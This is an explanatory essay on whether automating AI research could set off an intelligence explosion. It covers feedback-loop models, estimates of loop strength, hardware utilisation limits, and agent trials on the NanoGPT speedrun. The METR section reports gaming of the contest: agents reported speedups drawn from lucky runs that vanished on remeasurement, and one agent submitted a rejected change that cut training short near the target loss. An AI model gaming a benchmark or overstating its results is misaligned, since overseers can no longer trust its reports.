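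Another reason for caution, Cunningham and colleagues suggest, is that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems could look for methods that make better use of small training runs. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent, but nobody knows how much such a search would find.

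### The role of data

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that the usual estimates of algorithmic progress include gains that came from better data. Millidge compares Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, with Meta's Llama 2, from 2023. The two have nearly the same architecture and training setup, but Qwen3 is far more capable. Millidge attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's larger dataset, which is much closer to the tasks that people want models to do and that benchmarks test.

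Millidge based this judgement on experience, without detailed evidence, and proposed checking it by training old and new designs on old and new data. Patel and Han later ran such an experiment. They trained seven model designs on seven public datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run, and tested the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the computation needed to reach a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

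Millidge seems to be right about small pretraining runs. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less in large models, which have room to learn from lower-quality text too. Most of the datasets were also selected from the same web scrapes, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering the same text again. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, which has produced many of the gains since 2024.

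Patel and Han estimate that the combined improvement was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, which is less than the 44 times obtained by multiplying the separate figures of 12 and 3.7. Their yearly rate is about half the threefold estimate, partly because their runs were too small to show gains that depend on scale.

It isn't clear whether the importance of data makes a feedback loop stronger or weaker. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who points out that many past improvements in data are the kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of data and comparing the results. Such gains may also depend less on ever-larger training runs. Ho thinks it possible but uncertain that better reinforcement learning environments could drive an intelligence explosion on their own.

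Millidge takes nearly the opposite view. Companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers for one skill after another. Millidge sees the need for this work as a sign that current models lack the general ability to learn that would make a rapid takeoff possible. On this view, benchmark scores rise partly because developers have covered more skills, so they are weaker evidence of how a model would handle something new.

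### Efficiency explosions and intelligence explosions

Many recent models count AI labour as computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. Halving the computation that each artificial researcher needs therefore doubles the workforce, which then looks for further savings. Ord distinguishes the resulting efficiency explosion from an actual intelligence explosion, which he notes is left unmodelled.

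Ord doubts that even this much extra computation would produce greater intelligence across the board. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with a clear way to score an answer. The choice of a research question or the quality of a long-term plan is much harder to score. Ord argues that current methods might stop improving in areas like these, even with unlimited effective compute.

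In Ord's example, the number of tasks a system completes between mistakes can grow without limit, but its reliability can never exceed 100 percent. A system that makes one mistake in 100 tasks is 99 percent reliable, and one that makes one mistake in a million tasks is 99.9999 percent reliable. Even a system that never made a mistake would only have mastered that set of tasks. Effective compute could similarly grow without limit while the range of things a model can do stays limited.

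Cunningham and colleagues allow for this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow kind, so progress in AI research could accelerate without a matching acceleration elsewhere. They find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. They expect the same pattern to favour mathematics, software and other work that is easy to check over messier fields.

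The model with the highest overall score may not lead in every subject, even among subjects where answers are easy to check. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall ECI in September 2026 and set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics version of the index. On the software engineering version, it scored 164, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

The division could also limit the feedback loop. AI systems might become excellent at raising benchmark scores but remain poor at finding breakthroughs that let a model learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. Gains in narrow ability would then lead mainly to further narrow improvements.

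People who take an explosion seriously can reasonably reply that an efficiency explosion is only a lower bound, since the fastest route would presumably combine efficiency gains with research on greater intelligence. Work on a narrow problem can also lead to something much broader, as it did with the transformer, which began as a design for machine translation. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that, while trying to raise a benchmark score, discovers how to learn from very few examples and how to keep learning while people use it.

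The lower bound is conditional, however, because the efficiency model that Ord discusses starts with AI that can already do research as well as a person. If the systems are good only at problems with a clear score, a million copies might find every remaining efficiency gain in the kernels and data filters without inventing a new way to learn. Having that many copies would make such an invention more likely but wouldn't guarantee it.

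Ho wonders why people haven't already found methods that greatly improve models without more computation, if they are easy to find. Ho leans against a runaway acceleration, mainly because computing power is limited, but gives roughly a 15 percent chance of a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year if AI research is automated. If the ECI conversion held over such a range, that gain would be worth about 75 points, or five years of progress at the recent pace.

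## When a gain compounds: the condition for self-sustaining acceleration

A 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year would require a steady supply of good ideas, and each improvement would also have to speed up the search for the next one.

Suppose a company finds a change that makes training 10 percent more efficient, and then finds nothing else. This one-off gain makes every later run cheaper, but efficiency stays at its new level. If the company instead finds another 10 percent every month, efficiency grows exponentially, roughly tripling each year. The curve bends upward on an ordinary chart, but the growth rate stays at 10 percent a month. Growth accelerates only if that rate rises, for example because the next 10 percent takes three weeks to find and the one after that takes two.

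Anthropic describes both steady and accelerating growth in a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. The company calls a gain in algorithmic efficiency a "compute multiplier" and writes that these multipliers "stack". Two fourfold multipliers would make a sixteenfold gain, although the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that real gains partly overlap. Stacking alone is compatible with steady growth and would happen even if people found every multiplier. Anthropic predicts acceleration only when it adds that Claude will discover multipliers by itself, so that their number grows faster and faster.

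### Jones's model of research

Cunningham and colleagues build their analysis on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe research in general. Applied to AI, it reads, apart from a constant:

yearly improvement in *A* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1 − β)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *L* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. It is below one if they get in each other's way or duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly further improvement gets harder as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

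growth rate of *A* = *L*^λ / *A*^β

If β is above zero and the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as efficiency rises. When λ and β both equal one, for example, a team that takes one year to double efficiency will take two years for the next doubling and four for the one after. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the company would also have to double the team every year.

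More generally, steady growth in efficiency requires steady growth in research effort, and efficiency's growth rate is λ/β times that of research effort. This ratio is the return to research. If it is 2, a company that doubles its research effort every year will eventually quadruple its efficiency every year.

Most industries fit this picture. Economists have found that steady progress takes ever more research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that past discoveries don't help researchers enough to produce acceleration on their own. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found with an economic model of AI research that ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out. The models that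 predict explosions also include this effect, and an explosion occurs in them when research effort grows fast enough to compensate.

### Adding AI to the loop

In Jones's equation, research effort is an outside input. If AI systems do some of the research, part of that effort comes from the technology itself. Better algorithms make a model more capable, the more capable model adds to research effort, and the extra effort produces better algorithms.

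Each link in this loop has an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of three of them:

loop strength = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

Suppose that 1 percent more efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, that each 1 percent of capability adds 0.3 percent to research effort, and that the return to research is 1. The loop strength is then 2 × 0.3 × 1, or 0.6. An initial efficiency gain of 1 percent leads to a further gain of 0.6 percent, then 0.36 percent, and so on. The later gains add to the first one, but they shrink toward zero. If the loop strength were 1.2, each gain would be larger than the one before.

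*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches the same threshold by a different method. It divides the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If the result is above one, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below one, they fade. The agreement supports the mathematics, but it doesn't show whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

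Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a simple numerical example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI needs only half as much computing power to run, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each is as productive as the first. The outcome depends on how many more papers the next doubling of efficiency takes:

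| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed triple each time | Papers needed double each time | Papers needed rise by half each time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 4 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 8 papers, 2 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |
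| Fourth | 8 | 54 papers, 6.8 months | 16 papers, 2 months | 6.8 papers, 0.8 months |
| Loop strength | | 0.63 | 1 | 1.71 |

Research gets harder in all three cases. If the number of papers needed for each doubling triples, it grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows but never stops. If the number doubles, it grows as fast as the workforce, and progress is exponential. If it rises by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last.

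Taken literally, this last case would produce infinitely many doublings within eight months, because the example sets no minimum time for a doubling. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at a finite date. To reach infinity by then, the generation time (the time for one pass through the loop) would have to shrink rapidly towards zero.

The loop strength can also exceed one for a while and then fall back as the remaining improvements get harder to find. Burtsev proves that this decline must happen if a research approach has a finite ceiling and the feedback from AI stays limited. A new approach could raise the ceiling and start another period of acceleration.

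### The return to software research

Eth and Davidson define *r* as the number of times software doubles each time the total research done on it doubles. By software they mean everything that improves AI except chips, including data and training methods. A gain in capability counts as a doubling if it adds as much to the AI's research output as running twice as many copies would. Once AI does all the research, *r* equals the loop strength, and progress accelerates if *r* is above one.

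Researchers can therefore estimate the strength of a future loop from past human research. Epoch AI's best data came from image recognition, where the computing power needed to train a program to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Comparing this with growth in the number of researchers gave an *r* of 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. In other fields, the central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under a set of constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data needed in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Preliminary work by Epoch AI suggested that *r* for language models was at least as high as for image recognition.

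From this evidence, Eth and Davidson estimated a range of about 1 to 4, then lowered it to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where the supply of chips stops growing. In the past, researchers had more computing power for experiments every year. Larger machines also let them look for improvements at scales nobody had yet designed algorithms for. With a fixed set of chips, AI researchers would have neither advantage, so the historical data may understate how hard their task would be.

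The final range for *r* includes values above and below one, so progress could speed up or slow down. Even if progress slowed, the early gains could be dramatic. If software initially doubled in a month and *r* were 0.7, the next four doublings would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings would improve software about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If *r* were 3, the four doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

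The number of researchers is also a poor measure of research effort if their average ability or equipment changed over the period. The image-recognition figure measures savings in training, but the growing workforce in the numerical example depends on savings in running the AI. Linking the two requires estimating how many extra researchers a more capable model is equivalent to.

### How large would the acceleration be?

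Davidson and Thomas Houlden made such an estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their model begins when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AI researchers that think 30 times as fast. They hold the number of chips constant from then on and assume that work never pauses for safety checks or legal review.

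The equation for software (*S*) is a version of Jones's:

yearly improvement in *S* = (research effort)^λ × *S*^(1 − β)

Research effort is AI labour raised to the power α (alpha), multiplied by a fixed supply of computing power for experiments raised to the power 1 − α. AI labour is proportional to *S* because better software provides more or better AI researchers. Each doubling of software therefore takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the one before, and *r* equals λα/β. As software approaches a ceiling, *r* falls to zero.

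Davidson and Houlden start from the figure for image recognition and adjust it step by step:

| Reason for the adjustment | Estimate of *r* |
|---|---:|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers make further improvements after pretraining | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
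| Researchers get no larger machines to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Easier improvements run out before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

They treat 1.2 as a median, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which gives about a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates after AI takes over. The result depends heavily on the second step, in which they double *r* based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. Without that step, the final figure would be about 0.6, well below one.

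At their median values, progress accelerates only slightly, with each doubling taking about 3 percent less time than the one before (2^(0.25 − 0.3) ≈ 0.97). Most of the extra speed comes from the initial switch to AI researchers, which they expect to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

Based on many simulations with different values for each quantity, the paper estimates about a 60 percent chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance of fitting in more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace from software and chips together, and the paper assumes that software produced half of that progress. An eightfold speedup in software alone would therefore deliver four years of progress in a year, even if the pace never rose again. The 60 percent figure is thus a forecast about speed, and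 it happens to be close to the paper's separate estimate of the chance that progress accelerates.

Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. The distance to the ceiling is especially uncertain: they put it at 6 to 16 factors of ten, based partly on guesses about how far a computer could improve on the way a human brain learns. The model also assumes that AI can do all the research, so it can't show whether present systems are strengthening the loop enough to reach that point.

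### Is the loop strong enough today?

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate the strength of the present loop, in which people still do much of the work. They need a value for each of the three links.

The return to research can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency is estimated to triple every year. Research effort is assumed to have tripled each year too, because research staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the total supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. On these figures, the return is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1.

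The effect of efficiency on capability is 6.5, based on the ECI conversion described earlier. With a return of 1, the loop sustains itself if the remaining unknown, the effect of capability on research effort, is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model that scores one ECI point higher must raise a company's research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to 4.8, a gain of one point, had made its research 15 percent more productive.

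For the loop to sustain the recent pace of about 15 points a year without more people or chips, better models would have to multiply research effort by exp(15/6.5), or about tenfold, every year.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the threshold with Anthropic's own experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the coding tool Claude Code. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. If research effort rose fourfold over 16 points, each point added about 9 percent:

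4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

By this calculation, the loop falls short of the threshold. Its strength is 6.5 × ln(4)/16, or about 0.56.

Neither the fourfold uplift nor the return to research is well measured. Cunningham and colleagues think the uplift is very likely an overestimate, because it rests on people's impressions of their own work. It also describes human tasks, while research depends on computing power as well as labour. The figures also involve different models, since the survey was about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are the difference between Opus 4.8 and an older model.

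The return of 1 depends on an estimate of algorithmic progress that could be several times too high or too low. It also leaves out most of the recent growth in research effort by AI. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this made total research effort grow much faster than threefold a year, and efficiency didn't, the return would be below 1.

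Changing one input at a time in the formula shows how fragile the result is:

| Change to the calculation | Loop strength |
|---|---:|
| No change | 0.56 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess | 1.18 |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate for small models | 0.21 |
| AI makes researchers twice as productive, not four times | 0.28 |
| The fourfold uplift applies only to human labour, and labour is a third of research effort | 0.19 |

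Only one of these changes takes the loop past one, but it uses a respectable estimate. The labour figure is also plausible, since one study of leading models found that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing them. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

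The loop may also be getting stronger. The move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for AI research, while the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped a great deal. An average over 16 points could conceal a similar change. If the first eight points had raised research effort by a third and the next eight had tripled it, the total would still be fourfold, but the loop strength over the second half would be 6.5 × ln(3)/8, or about 0.89. Nobody has published measurements that would show whether this happened. It would be useful to give comparable research teams models that differ by a few ECI points and measure how much each team achieves.

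### What a weak loop still does

The same equations show that feedback can matter a great deal even with a loop strength below one, while outside inputs, such as people and chips, keep growing.

Let *h* be the growth rate of efficiency that outside inputs would produce on their own, *g* the growth rate with the loop included, and *s* the loop strength. In the long run, AI adds *s* × *g* to growth, so:

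*g* = *h* + *s* × *g*, and therefore *g* = *h* / (1 − *s*)

With a loop strength of 0.56, growth is 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times what it would otherwise be. Cunningham and colleagues don't calculate this multiplier, but it follows from their model if the loop strength stays constant. If outside inputs alone would double efficiency every year, the loop would make it increase almost fivefold every year. The full effect would take time, because each gain has to pass through the loop repeatedly.

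The multiplier rises steeply as the loop strength approaches the threshold, from 5 at a loop strength of 0.8 to 10 at 0.9. A company could therefore speed up greatly with a loop strength below one, but if the outside inputs stopped growing, *h* would fall to zero and the company's growth would gradually fade.

Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of whether a loop has passed the threshold, a point Burtsev also makes. In the simplest version of that model, adding chips or researchers speeds up progress without changing whether gains grow or fade from one cycle to the next. A loop that has only just passed the threshold amplifies gains so slowly at first that it looks like ordinary progress.

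A weak loop inside one company can also be part of a stronger loop that extends beyond it. Suppose that each gain at one of two similar companies leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large at the same company and 0.5 times as large at its rival, which copies the methods or uses the tools. Each company's own loop has a strength of only 0.6, but the combined loop has a strength of 1.1, which is above the threshold of one. Burtsev shows that a whole research field can accelerate this way even if no single laboratory could. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop through money, in which increased revenue from better AI pays for more chips and data. They expect this loop to be slower and leave it out of their estimate for the present.

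### Why Naam finds a larger gap

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a current strength of about 0.1 to 0.2. The calculation based on Anthropic's survey gives 0.56, so the loop would have to be only 1.8 times stronger.

Naam cites the paper by Cunningham and colleagues as the model behind his chart of loop strength, so the gap probably comes from the inputs. The paper itself offers a second way to estimate the effect of capability on research effort, based on what companies spend:

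effect of capability on research effort = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI

The spending share stands in for the importance of AI labour, assuming a company divides its budget sensibly. The factor γ (gamma) compares a more capable AI with a larger number of AI copies. Older research on the trade-off between training a model longer and letting it work longer on each problem implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3.

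There are no public figures for the spending share. If it were 10 percent, the loop strength would be between 6.5 × 0.15 × 0.1 and 6.5 × 0.3 × 0.1, or about 0.1 to 0.2, which is the range Naam's estimate implies. The survey's figures give nearly the same range if labour is a third of research effort, with a loop strength of 0.09 for a twofold uplift and 0.19 for a fourfold uplift. Either set of inputs could explain the difference, but the match doesn't prove that Naam used either.

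The lower range is probably closer to the truth for the past two years as a whole. The figure of 0.56 assumes that people's self-reported productivity gains are accurate and that all research effort grew by the same amount, and both assumptions push the result up. With a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, the multiplier on long-run growth would be only 1.1 to 1.25, so AI would have added little to the progress that more people and chips were already producing.

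But a low past average is a weaker guide to the coming years, because the share of research spending that goes to running AI may be changing fast. At a share of 50 percent, the formula gives a loop strength of 0.5 to nearly 1. With γ at 0.3, the loop would pass the threshold once the share rose slightly above half. With γ at 0.15, it would stay just below the threshold even if companies spent their whole research budgets on running AI, unless the return to research was above 1.

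OpenAI reported a hundredfold increase but not the starting share, so it is unclear how far this shift has gone. A starting share of 0.1 percent of research computing power would have grown to 10 percent, and one of 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

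## Whether training speedups can be repeated

The calculations of loop strength assume that there is always another improvement to find, even if it takes more work than the last. For training infrastructure, that assumption can't hold forever, because every chip has a maximum rate of arithmetic. If a program already runs at half that rate, nobody can make the same computation more than twice as fast on the same chip.

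### How much room the chips leave

Engineers measure how well a training run uses its chips by model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines it as:

MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak operations per second

A training run can be sped up further by at most a factor of 1/MFU. The guide's rule of thumb is to aim for an MFU above 40 percent, and a run at 40 percent could become at most 2.5 times as fast.

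Most published figures are fairly close to that. An online comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* collected the first five figures below, and the sixth comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

| Training run | Year | Chips | Share of peak speed | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | one V100 | 30% | 3.3× |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4s | 46% | 2.2× |
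| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100s | 38–43% | 2.3–2.6× |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% | 1.8× |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100s | 39% | 2.6× |
| Beam | 2026 | B300s | 21% | 4.8× |

The percentages depend on which peak you use, since chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 368 trillion operations per second on each H100 when training the DeepSeek-V3 model with 8-bit numbers. That is about 37 percent of the chip's peak for 16-bit numbers but only 19 percent of its 8-bit peak. Switching to lower precision can therefore raise the maximum training speed, as long as the coarser rounding doesn't damage the model.

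No large run gets close to 100 percent. Chips have to wait for data from one another, and the *Hitchhiker's Guide* puts this loss at about 10 to 15 percent with 64 GPUs. If engineers split a model into four stages on different chips, some chips also sit idle at the start and end of each batch, which loses another 15 to 25 percent. If the best achievable figure were 60 percent, a run at 40 percent could become at most 1.5 times as fast.

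Even going from 40 percent to the theoretical limit of 100 percent would add only about 6 points by the ECI conversion used earlier, or five months of progress at the recent pace. About 91 savings of 1 percent, each the size of AlphaEvolve's gain for Gemini, would reach that limit and leave nothing more to save.

### How far algorithms have come

Nobody knows how much further algorithms can improve, but they have already improved by much more than a factor of 2.5. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold improvement in training GPT-2, although this overstates the part that algorithms played. METR (2026) explains in an April note that the figure measures training time on fixed hardware, so it includes faster code as well as better methods. The number of operations fell by a factor of only 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. That leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for gains such as FlashAttention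 and lower-precision arithmetic.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, gives infrastructure a much smaller role. It compares the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019 and in 2024. Removing the effects of cheaper chips and fewer operations leaves a factor of about 2.25. The post finds a further factor of only 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. The first estimate is uncertain because some of its inputs could be off by a factor of four.

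The two analyses probably differ partly because they make different comparisons. Modern chips get much of their speed from circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which code from 2019 would hardly use, so the old code looks especially slow on a new chip. In any case, a seventeenfold gain in infrastructure can't happen again on chips that already run at 40 percent of their peak. No similar limit is known for the reduction in operations, and several more factors of ten are possible, according to the post.

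### When AI improves only part of the work

A low ceiling is one way for a series of gains to end. Cunningham and colleagues describe another, which applies even if the part that AI improves has no ceiling at all. Suppose training requires two processes whose costs add up, such as writing out attempts at a task and then updating the model's parameters. Total efficiency *A* then depends on the efficiency of each process:

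1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

Let both processes start with an efficiency of 2, so that total efficiency is 1, and let AI improve only the second:

| Improvement in the second process | *A*₁ | *A*₂ | Total efficiency | Second process's share of the remaining cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Tenfold | 2 | 20 | 1.82 | 9% |
| Hundredfold | 2 | 200 | 1.98 | 1% |

The first tenfold improvement raises total efficiency by 82 percent, and the next raises it by 9 percent. No further improvement can raise the total above twice its original level. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the cost of training instead of the running time of one piece of code.

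The feedback loop weakens as the gains shrink. A 1 percent improvement in the second process raises total efficiency by 0.5 percent at the start but by only 0.09 percent after the tenfold improvement. If the loop through this process had a strength of 1.2 at first, its strength would now be about 0.2, assuming nothing else had changed.

Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, meaning an acceleration that sustains itself for a while and then stalls. It can stall because the improved part has reached its limit or because the other parts now use most of the resources. Progress could pick up again if AI began to improve the bottleneck too. They expect AI to help most where testing a change takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new architectures, which take far more resources to test.

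### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of repeated optimisation is the NanoGPT speedrun, mentioned earlier as a test for Claude. In *Modded-NanoGPT*, Jordan (2024) asks contributors to train a language model to a fixed loss on a collection of web text as fast as possible, using eight H100 chips. The model has about 124 million parameters, similar to the smallest version of GPT-2. Contributors may change almost anything except the data.

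| Date | Record time |
|---|---:|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes |
| Mid-October 2024 | 15.2 minutes |
| Mid-November 2024 | 5.03 minutes |
| Late January 2025 | 2.93 minutes |
| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes |

The record time in the NanoGPT speedrun fell by a factor of 15 in the first eight months and by a factor of 2 in the next fourteen. Most of the savings came from doing less computation. By early 2025, for example, the model needed 0.73 billion tokens of text instead of 10 billion. Faster code contributed less. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* accounts for 28 seconds of savings, and attributes roughly 9 of them to engineering and the rest to changes in the model and its training.

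Some of the early speedup came from applying techniques that were already known. METR's April note sorted the 77 records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques 3 times as fast, and ideas invented for the speedrun 1.6 times as fast. Only one of the first 20 records was based on an invented idea, compared with a third of the later ones. By then, contributors had used much of what was already known and had to find new ideas themselves.

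After that, progress was slower but steady. In July, METR (2026) estimated the human work behind each record from interviews with two leading contributors and a language model's analysis of the code. In the early phase, a 1 percent speedup cost about $200 of labour. Later it cost about $2,500, or 16 hours of work, and that cost hardly changed while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half. That steady cost would put β, the rate at which research gets harder in Jones's equation, near zero.

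A β near zero would strongly support the case for an intelligence explosion. But METR doubts that the working time needed for each further speedup would stay constant over a wider range, and the estimates of working time are rough. The contributors said their tools and intuition got better as the remaining ideas got harder to find, and these two effects may have cancelled out. Some of the improvement in tools may have come from AI, in which case the research got harder by more than the steady working time suggests.

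### What agents add on their own

METR also tested how much AI agents (models that plan and carry out work on their own) could improve the record. It gave six models the code of the 78th record, which trained in 85.56 seconds, and let each work for up to five days with 32 H100s. Each run had a budget of $10,000, including the cost of the chips.

The apparent speedups from the older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR repeated the measurements, because training times vary by chance and the agents had picked lucky runs. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. At the estimated price of human work, a person with the same $10,000 budget would have achieved about 4 percent.

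METR summarises such results with an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets and the person on larger ones. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, but these figures depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1 percent speedup by a person costs $1,000, both horizons fall below $200, and if it costs $10,000, they rise to $14,400 and $9,400.

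The newer models gained a similar amount from each doubling of expenditure, so each further improvement cost more than the last. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants of its solution, most of them new combinations of the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer called the agents' work "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted changes that accounted for only half to three fifths of the speedup. One rejected change stopped training part of the network once the loss was close to the target, which helps in this contest but is of little use elsewhere.

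The maintainer did like some of the ideas. GPT-5.5 found from its timing logs that loading data was slowing training, and rewrote the data-loading code for a gain of about 0.4 percent. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost, so METR thinks a more economical setup would have lowered it, but probably wouldn't have raised the maximum speedup.

Agents went further in a related contest to reach the target loss in the fewest training steps. Contestants may change the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into parameter updates) and a few settings, but not the model. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by two agents, one running on GPT-5.5 and the other on Claude Opus 4.7. They used about 14,000 chip-hours on some 10,000 training runs. The Claude agent reached 3,100 steps in its first session, 3,040 in the next, and 2,930 in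 the last, beating the human record of 2,990.

The last session brought a bigger gain than the one before it, but people had published better methods in the meantime, and the agents built on them. Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, concluded that the agents needed new human records to keep improving. In a separate session where every idea had to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The staff also stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on the work but sometimes to enforce the rules or help an agent when it was stuck.

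In August, Prime Intellect removed that source of ideas by running the same contest without internet access. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports on 153 runs, each on eight H200 chips. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 did best, reaching 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, which closed 82 percent of the gap. It saved 280 steps in the first day and 284 in the remaining 7.7 days, so its pace fell to about 37 steps a day.

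The choice of model also made a large difference. After 24 hours, GPT-5.5 had saved 56 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 had saved 110, and Fable 5 had saved 280. Prime Intellect found that most models came up with similar ideas and that the stronger ones tested them more carefully. No run produced a fundamentally new method. The agents also started well behind the human record, so they had many known improvements to rediscover, whereas METR's agents started close to the best code available.

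Karpathy's autoresearch experiment of March 2026 had a smaller budget. An agent edited the code that trains a small language model, ran it for about five minutes on one H100, and kept the edit if the loss improved. In two days it tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Together, those 20 cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent, an average of a little over half a percent each. Karpathy had missed all of them when he tuned the code by hand, but he described the agents as "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

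### Low apples and high apples

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer an explanation for why agents start fast and then stall. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A person can eventually reach all of them, while an agent finds the low ones quickly and can't reach the rest. If *q* is the share of apples within the agent's reach, then:

apples remaining = *q* × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *q*) × e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

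Here *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds apples. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so it does not help find the high apples.

Suppose the agent can reach 30 percent of the apples and searches ten times as fast per dollar as a person. If one unit of money would let a person working alone find about a tenth of all the apples, the results are:

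| Money spent | Found by the agent alone | Found by the person alone |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 unit | 19% | 10% |
| 2 units | 26% | 18% |
| 4 units | 29% | 33% |
| 8 units | 30% | 55% |

The agent is ahead at first, but the last four units of money spent on it add almost no progress. Running the same agent twice doesn't give twice the progress, even if its first run was worth a week of an expert's time. The company does best to use the agent until its returns drop to the human level and then go back to paying people. When a better model arrives that can get further before its returns drop, the company gets another round of quick gains.

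In the previous section's models, better AI speeds up research permanently, whereas here each new AI model gives a one-time jump. The jumps can still become self-sustaining, but only if each extension of an agent's reach exposes enough new improvements to extend the next model's reach by even more. That depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of today's agents, which nobody has measured.

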